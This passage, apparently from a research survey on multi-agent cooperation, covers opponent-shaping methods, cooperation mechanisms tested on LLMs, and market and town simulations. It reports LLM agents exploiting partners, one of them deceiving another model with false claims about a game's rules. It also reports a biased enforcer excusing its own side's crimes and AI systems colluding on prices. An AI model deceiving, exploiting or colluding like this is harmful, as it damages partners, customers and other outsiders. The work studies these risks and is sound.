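The first factor measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent. The second measures how the agent's own policy affects the direction of the partner's learning. In the running example, an agent always gains from its partner's cooperation, so the added term pushes the agent towards any change that makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, such as cooperating more after the partner cooperates and less after it defects.

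Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged 1.94 a round. The table gives final returns for different pairings from a further test, again in the running example's units. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner is using LOLA.

| Agent's rule | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA | Partner uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 | 1.54, 1.54 |
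| **LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.86, 1.83 |

Two independent learners are not in a learning equilibrium, since either designer could raise their agent's return from 1.01 to 1.72 by switching to LOLA. Two LOLA agents are in equilibrium if designers can choose only among these three rules. When a LOLA agent shapes an independent learner, the independent learner gets less than the LOLA agent but more than the 1.01 it gets with another independent learner, so it is not exploited.

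### Advantage Alignment

LOLA is hard to use with large networks because its added term involves every pair of parameters. Duque and colleagues found a simpler update, called Advantage Alignment, by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and more often takes actions with higher expected returns. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it does than the agent expected in that situation. The first agent changes its policy π in proportion to

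E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( A₁(t) + βγ H(t) A₂(t) ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where H(t) is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most.

- A₁(t) is the ordinary policy-gradient term. It makes actions that benefit the agent more likely.
- A₂(t) is how much better the current step turned out for the partner than expected.
- H(t) records how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far.
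- β sets how much shaping counts. At 0, the agent is an independent learner.

The product H(t) A₂(t) has four cases:

| How things have gone for the agent | Current action helps the partner | Current action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than expected** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Worse than expected** | Less likely | More likely |

An agent can influence how its partner learns because the partner judges its own earlier moves partly by what the agent did afterwards. If the agent helps the partner after moves that benefited the agent, those moves become more valuable to the partner.

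Suppose two agents in the running example have been choosing at random, with β at 1 and γ at 0.9. In the second round, cooperating puts an agent 0.5 below its own average and its partner 1 above the partner's. If the partner cooperated in the first round, the agent got 1 more than average, so the weight on cooperating now is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.31, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the partner defected, the weight is −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, and cooperation becomes less likely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents did learn something close to tit-for-tat.

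The added term is provably zero when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so it will not disturb steady cooperation. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move agents away from it once they have completely settled there.

### Language models that resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model. They used three games of ten rounds each:

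- a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that the model would be less likely to recognise it;
- Split, in which two agents claim shares of hats, books and balls that each values at 1 or 10, and an item is divided in proportion to the claims if these exceed the supply;
- Trust-and-Split, in which the agents divide coins after each has sent a message. Each agent privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so neither knows its own value without learning the other's hand.

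In both splitting games, the total is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it more. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learn after each round whether their partner told the truth.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led every model tested, including Llama and Gemma models, to play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split are ordinary learners, and the cooperators there learned from the sum of both agents' rewards. In Split, both types of agent follow fixed rules.

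| Pair | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

If we take the greedy pairs as the result of learning alone, exploitation by greedy partners was only 0.5 in Split and 1.3 in Trust-and-Split for the Advantage Alignment agents, compared with 14.2 and 10.0 for unconditional cooperators. However, the Advantage Alignment agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, which got 37.1 against them in Trust-and-Split, instead of the 49.9 they got with each other.

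These averages cover eight training runs, and in each splitting game two runs ended in greedy play. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split scored 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46, close to the score for full cooperation. The method seems to work either well or hardly at all, which matters to a designer who can do only one run.

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With β at 0, all runs became greedy. Training only against the agent's current version, without a store of older versions, ended cooperation in Split. In Trust-and-Split, learning stalled unless the researchers compared games with the same random events. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games.

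New agents were also trained to exploit frozen ones in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to succeed after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate which hand wins, and the larger model accepted the false claim. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

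### The same tool used to exploit

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models to influence how other agents learn, for their own benefit. Their method, ShapeLLM, needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The two agents, both based on the small model Gemma 2 2B, play five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner updates its policy after each episode. The shaper updates only after all five, to raise its total reward across them. It can therefore learn to give up reward early if this changes the partner's later behaviour. The shaper sees the last round and a running count of past outcomes.

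The table gives average rewards per round after training. The last column uses Chelărescu's comparison with learning alone.

| Game | Shaper | Partner | Partner if both learn independently | Partner's exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| Chicken | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 | 0 |
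| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 0 |

A lone defector gets 4 in this Prisoner's Dilemma, so the shaper was defecting almost every time while its partner kept cooperating. In Chicken, an agent does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both lose heavily if neither swerves. Independent learners ended with one agent getting 3 and the other 1, and which one got 3 varied between runs. The shaper always got the 3. In the last game, mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3, and the shaper led its partner to cooperate.

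Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. When they gave an independent learner counts of past outcomes within the episode, both agents still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper also succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. But all the agents were built on the same small model and could communicate only through their actions.

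### What a learner's guarantee is worth

A better learning rule might protect the partner. One standard guarantee limits regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned against the other player's actual moves than the learner did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever the other player does. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can gain when it knows that it faces such a learner.

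Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could get by publicly committing to a fixed mix of actions when the other player responds as well as it can. They proved that, in games where the learner has no dominated action, a player can get almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. In Chicken, committing to go straight yields a payoff of 3, about what the ShapeLLM agent obtained.

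The player can get even more against many common no-regret rules, which favour whichever action has the best record so far. The following game slightly simplifies Deng and colleagues' example. The player chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the player's reward is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

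No fixed mix of Top and Bottom earns the player more than 0. But suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

1. During the first half, Left earns the learner 0.1 a round, so the learner settles on it. Middle's record falls to −500.
2. After the switch, Left loses 1 a round. Its record drops below that of Right after 50 rounds.
3. The learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the player gets 2 each time. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its record only recovers to 0 at the end.

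The player averages 0.9 a round. The learner gets about 0 and has no regret, because no single action would have done better over the whole game. A stronger guarantee, no swap regret, means that the learner also could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Here, the learner would have gained 450 by replacing Right with Middle. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a player cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner with only two actions.

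Such a plan may be difficult to carry out in larger games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best strategy is computationally hard even against this common class of learners.

The theorem does not cover the running example because cooperation is a dominated action there. If the partner's moves are held fixed, the agent would have earned 1 more by defecting in every round in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner must therefore end up defecting nearly all the time, even with a tit-for-tat partner that would have rewarded cooperation. The no-regret guarantee would have prevented the continued losses that ShapeLLM's partners suffered in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but, like refusing all incentives, it also prevents cooperation.

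### When both agents shape

LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as arrogant behaviour, in which each agent tries to shape its partner without allowing for the partner's attempts to shape it. In Foerster and colleagues' test, a second-order agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, received less reward against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did.

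Even so, two agents that each try to take advantage of the other can end up cooperating. Suppose an agent in the running example cooperates five times in seven after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 1.43 a round on average and the agent gets 2.29. A patient partner will keep cooperating, because defecting would leave it with 1 a round. Game theorists call such a policy extortion, following a 2012 paper by William Press and Freeman Dyson. The partner is not exploited in Chelărescu's sense, but it gets the smaller share of the gains.

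When two extorters meet, each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises what the partner gives in the next round by 10/7 on average. Both players therefore have a reason to cooperate more often after their partner cooperates, and if they do so every time, they are playing tit-for-tat.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) observed a similar progression in neural networks that could adapt within a game using its history. They first trained an agent against many fixed policies, which taught it to infer its partner's policy and respond to it. They then trained a new agent against a frozen copy of the first, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative.

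Agents also learned to cooperate without these separate stages when they played half their games against random fixed policies and half against another learner. They defected if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them what kind of partner they faced. These results come only from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and depend on both agents continuing to learn, as the frozen agent was still exploited.

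### Telling protection from exploitation

One cannot tell from the algorithm alone whether an agent will protect itself or exploit others. ShapeLLM produced mutual cooperation when that benefited the shaper most, and severe exploitation otherwise. An Advantage Alignment agent cooperated with its own kind, was cautious with greedy partners and was somewhat exploitative with unconditional cooperators.

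Chelărescu's measure can distinguish these outcomes afterwards, if someone has also trained the partner without the shaper. A designer could apply it before release by pairing an agent with a cooperator, a greedy agent and a fresh learner, then comparing what each partner earns with what it would have earned without the agent. A short test could end while the partner is still doing well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ShapeLLM agent first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and only later withdrew most of what remained. Extortion would also pass the test because it leaves the partner better off than learning alone, so the test needs to record how the agents divide the gains.

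### Limits in practice

Methods for shaping how a partner learns differ in what information they need about the partner. LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them from its actions. In Coin, LOLA agents with the true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but those with estimates did so only about 60% of the time. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A designer who trains both agents in a simulation has this information, but a competitor has little reason to share it. ShapeLLM needs only the partner's actions, which makes it the method best suited to shaping an unfamiliar partner, but it also has the clearest record of exploitation.

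According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA cannot be used for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment took about 48 hours per run on a single high-end processor for Trust-and-Split, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not transfer easily to another model, Olmo 3 7B. When the researchers kept the settings they had used for Qwen, Olmo began to produce malformed text in all three runs.

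*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents, which adds a term for each partner. Every term uses the same record of how well things have gone for the agent, so the update does not distinguish a partner that helped from one that did harm. The method can still work in a group. Duque and colleagues tested it in a version of Harvest where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. The copies averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best other method, although the 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs.

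Retaliation cannot teach a partner whose policy is fixed, so it only limits the agent's losses. An agent that stops learning can still be exploited. GPT-OSS-120B kept the same parameters throughout its games, so the agent training against it had as long as it needed to find a weakness. The frozen Advantage Alignment agent withstood the same kind of attack because it had already learned to retaliate.

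## The mechanisms tested side by side

Researchers have mostly tested each remedy with its own agents and games, so it is hard to tell which works best. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four of them (repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts) using the same language models. All four can in theory support full cooperation, but in the tests contracts and mediation came closest to it, while reputation fell far short.

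### Six models in four dilemmas

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and, except under reputation, tried every combination of models three times. They used four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma is the running example.
- The public goods game works as before, with three players who each contribute 1 or nothing and a multiplier of 1.5.
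- The trust game resembles the earlier one, but both players choose at the same time.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 pays until both sellers name 2, although both would have earned 5 by naming 5.

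Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round. In a simple version, players see each partner's recent rounds. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the agents that partner met, and of the agents those agents met. For mediation and contracts, every model proposes terms and the players vote. Each player then decides whether to delegate to the mediator or, in the case of contracts, whether to sign.

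### What the theorem leaves open

Let s* be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and let a be another outcome that every player prefers:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism then has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of a. Repetition and reputation require a high enough probability of another round, and reputation also requires the fuller records. In each proof, everyone plays their part of a and returns to s* after any deviation. In the running example, a defector under repetition gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in every later round, an expected total loss of 4 when the continuation probability is 0.8.

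In the experiments, agents saw only three rounds of history, and for that case the proof establishes only the weaker result, a Nash equilibrium. The loss from betrayal exceeds the gain by the smallest margin in the trust game, where a trustee gains 10 by betraying and then loses at least 6 in each of the next three rounds, a total of at least 11.7 after discounting.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. An agent that signs a contract alone gains nothing, because the contract has no effect until the others sign. Christoffersen and colleagues' scheme rules out such outcomes, but it lets one proposer take all the gains.

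Agents can escape universal defection more easily under some mechanisms than under others. In the running example with a continuation probability of 0.8, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once over a quarter of partners use it. Reputation has the same threshold if agents defect only on partners in bad standing and always judge standing correctly. With a well-designed mediator or contract, joining never lowers an agent's payoff and raises it whenever the partner joins too, so any share of joiners above zero is enough. These thresholds suggest that mediation and contracts would do best, but they give no reason to expect reputation to do worse than repetition.

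### How much the models cooperated

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The results for single games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
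| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of contracts' lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Without it, the averages would be 0.78 for contracts and 0.77 for mediation. Repetition did better than both in the trust game, so the overall ranking depends on which games the average includes.

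The average leaves out the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Simple reputation did best in this game, with the models averaging 4.96 out of a possible 5, compared with 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. A partner's good record can give an agent the assurance it needs to cooperate in the stag hunt.

### When better-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a calculation in which strategies that score better become more common. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and updated each share x 1,000 times:

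xᵢ ← xᵢ exp(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(0.1 fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is model i's average payoff against the current mix. If one model scores one point more than another, its share of the mix grows by about 10.5% relative to the other's at each step. The models do not change. The calculation represents users switching to whichever model earns more.

Without a mechanism, this pressure removed the more cooperative models and lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favoured models that cooperated on the right terms, and the average rose almost to 1. The starting mix of models probably mattered, at least under repetition, where a population of almost all defectors could have stayed that way.

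The calculation requires a fixed payoff for every combination of models. Reputation doesn't provide one, because how two models treat each other depends on what each has done with earlier partners. The effect of this pressure on reputation is therefore unknown. Reputation might also improve, and its 0.23 and 0.32 can be compared only with the other averages before adaptation.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

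With contracts and mediators, one capable model can propose good terms for everyone and the others only have to recognise them, whereas under repetition and reputation each model has to work out a good policy for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and so cooperate. If two players each have an independent 80% chance of proposing good terms, at least one of them will do so 96% of the time.

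A signed contract also makes the final decision easier, since a good one makes cooperation the best action whatever the others do. Mediation requires an agent to see why delegating is in its interest, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was dominant and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". As models like these became rarer, mediation caught up with contracts.

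Reputation requires the most interpretation. An agent has to judge whether a partner's past defection was exploitation or a justified response to a defector, a distinction that image scoring does not make. The fuller records contain the information needed to make it, but the models cooperated less when given those records than when given the simple ones. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record did not bring the reward that the theorem relies on. Many models defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, which gave later partners bad records to react to.

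In the Prisoner's Dilemma, simple reputation worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The average payoff was 1.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 and 1.32 at 0.9. The models were probably not weighing future rewards the way the proof assumes.

Long records can harm cooperation even when partners never change. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play up to 500 rounds while seeing between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds and in 21% when it saw 80. Replacing the history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the models were reacting to old defections and not just struggling with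 long prompts. In CoopEval, the length of the history hardly changed the results for repetition, but the histories covered only two to four rounds.

Gossip did help the language models in ALIGN, perhaps because they passed on judgments in words, whereas CoopEval's models had to form their own judgments from lists of actions. No experiment has tested both kinds of information with the same models.

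### Who was exploited

These models do not learn during play, so Chelărescu's comparison with learning alone does not apply directly. The nearest equivalent is the payoff a model could have secured by always defecting, which is 1 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game.

By this standard, GPT-4o was the main victim without a mechanism. It averaged 0.72 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it often cooperated with defectors. It averaged 1.75 with repetition, 1.31 with mediation and 1.61 with contracts, so all three protected it on average.

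With contracts, the victim was instead Claude, which averaged only 0.85 in the public goods game. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 a player gets when everyone cooperates. Any player could veto a contract, so Claude probably signed terms that were worse for it than refusing. Its three runs varied so much that a single bad run may account for the loss. Under reputation with the fuller records, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.95 in the same game, also slightly less than it could have guaranteed itself.

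As the population adapted, Claude's average with contracts rose to 1.15. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts, but that this usually stops being a problem once GPT-4o and Qwen, which defect occasionally, become less common. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen fell from the second-highest score to the second-lowest. Exploitation declined because exploiters and easy victims both became rare, not because any victim learned to protect itself. A user who kept a weak model could still do badly. In the Traveler's Dilemma with contracts, GPT-4o averaged 2.31 in the original mix and 1.56 against the adapted population, less than the 2 it could have secured by always naming 2.

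### Beyond perfect enforcement and one-shot games

CoopEval builds every mechanism on a one-shot game, enforces all agreements perfectly, and includes no models trained to exploit others. Other comparisons relax some of these conditions, and their results are more consistent for mediators than for contracts.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 traders built on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader made one good and needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated. The table gives the honest traders' average total utility over all rounds.

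| Mechanism | Utility | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | If both traders delegated, neither could cheat |
| Changing partners | 1,352 | Traders dropped links to cheats |
| Regulator | 1,288 | An outside program fined and suspended offenders |
| Messages only | 1,209 | Traders also remembered past partners |
| Contracts | 1,130 | A trader in breach paid a penalty of 6 |
| Reputation | 1,105 | Everyone saw a running score |
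| Complaints | 852 | Victims paid a fee to file |
| Sanctions | 685 | Traders paid to punish others |

Contracts did worse than messages alone, partly because traders had to negotiate a new one for each deal, whereas CoopEval's players needed only one for the whole game. The traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models also struggle to agree on useful contracts when a lot depends on chance, though they succeed when little does.

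Ng and Shen then wrote six prompts for cheats that tried to undermine mediation. Under the most damaging prompt, cheats cited real trades and added uncheckable accusations about motives. This lowered honest traders' utility by 13%, but the market survived. Each result comes from a single run, and the first hostile prompt appeared to raise honest traders' utility by 14%. Small differences, such as the one between contracts and messages, may therefore be noise.

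*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons, each based on a simple game. Without an added mechanism, six models chose the action with the best total outcome 62% of the time. Adding a mediator to the story raised this rate by 31 percentage points, and adding a binding contract raised it by 3. In Chicken, telling models about a contract often led them to go straight because they expected the other side to swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

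These studies use the same labels for different mechanisms. Cobben and colleagues tested contracts that fix actions, and tested payments separately. Their mediator only recommends actions, which leaves defection dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so models that cooperated there were following advice against their own interest. A model trained harder to maximise its own reward might ignore that advice. Framing also affects cooperation. Across 15 models, pairs cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but models defected about 91% of the time when shown only the payoffs. CoopEval showed models bare payoffs and told them to maximise points, which may partly explain why they almost always defected without a mechanism.

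Enforcement can fail if the enforcer takes sides. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town where agents built on Grok models could steal, assault others and set fires. When agents belonged to three organisations and an honest host checked every action, there were no crimes. When the host favoured its own organisation, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of their false accusations. A shared record that every organisation checked for itself prevented both problems in all ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the underlying protocol, and the agents had no way to attack it.

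Punishing offenders worked poorly. In one of the town studies, a single agent received 54 of 57 sanctions, and sanctioned agents typically offended again within a simulated hour. These agents were prompted language models, so the result may not apply to agents that learn from their losses.

### Cooperation against outsiders

CoopEval's theorem requires an outcome to benefit every player, but it does not cover effects on anyone outside the game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a score of 1 means that two sellers have both kept their price at 5 instead of competing it down to 2. This cooperation between the sellers would be price-fixing from their customers' point of view. Contracts raised the score from 0.06 to 0.71.

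*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. These systems may collude without any added mechanism. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites simulations in which reinforcement learners developed collusive prices without being told to. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) describes language models that divided up a market without openly agreeing to. Rivalry with outsiders may also strengthen cooperation within a group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that several models cooperated especially often with their own side when repeated play was combined with competition between groups.

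Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise caution in using their work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of reputation systems that help criminals trust one another, and leaves open when better cooperation benefits society overall. An enforcer can inspect contracts and mediators, so it could either reject terms that fix prices or require the consent of everyone the terms affect. Repetition offers no such control, because two sellers that have learned to punish each other's discounts need no written agreement or enforcer.
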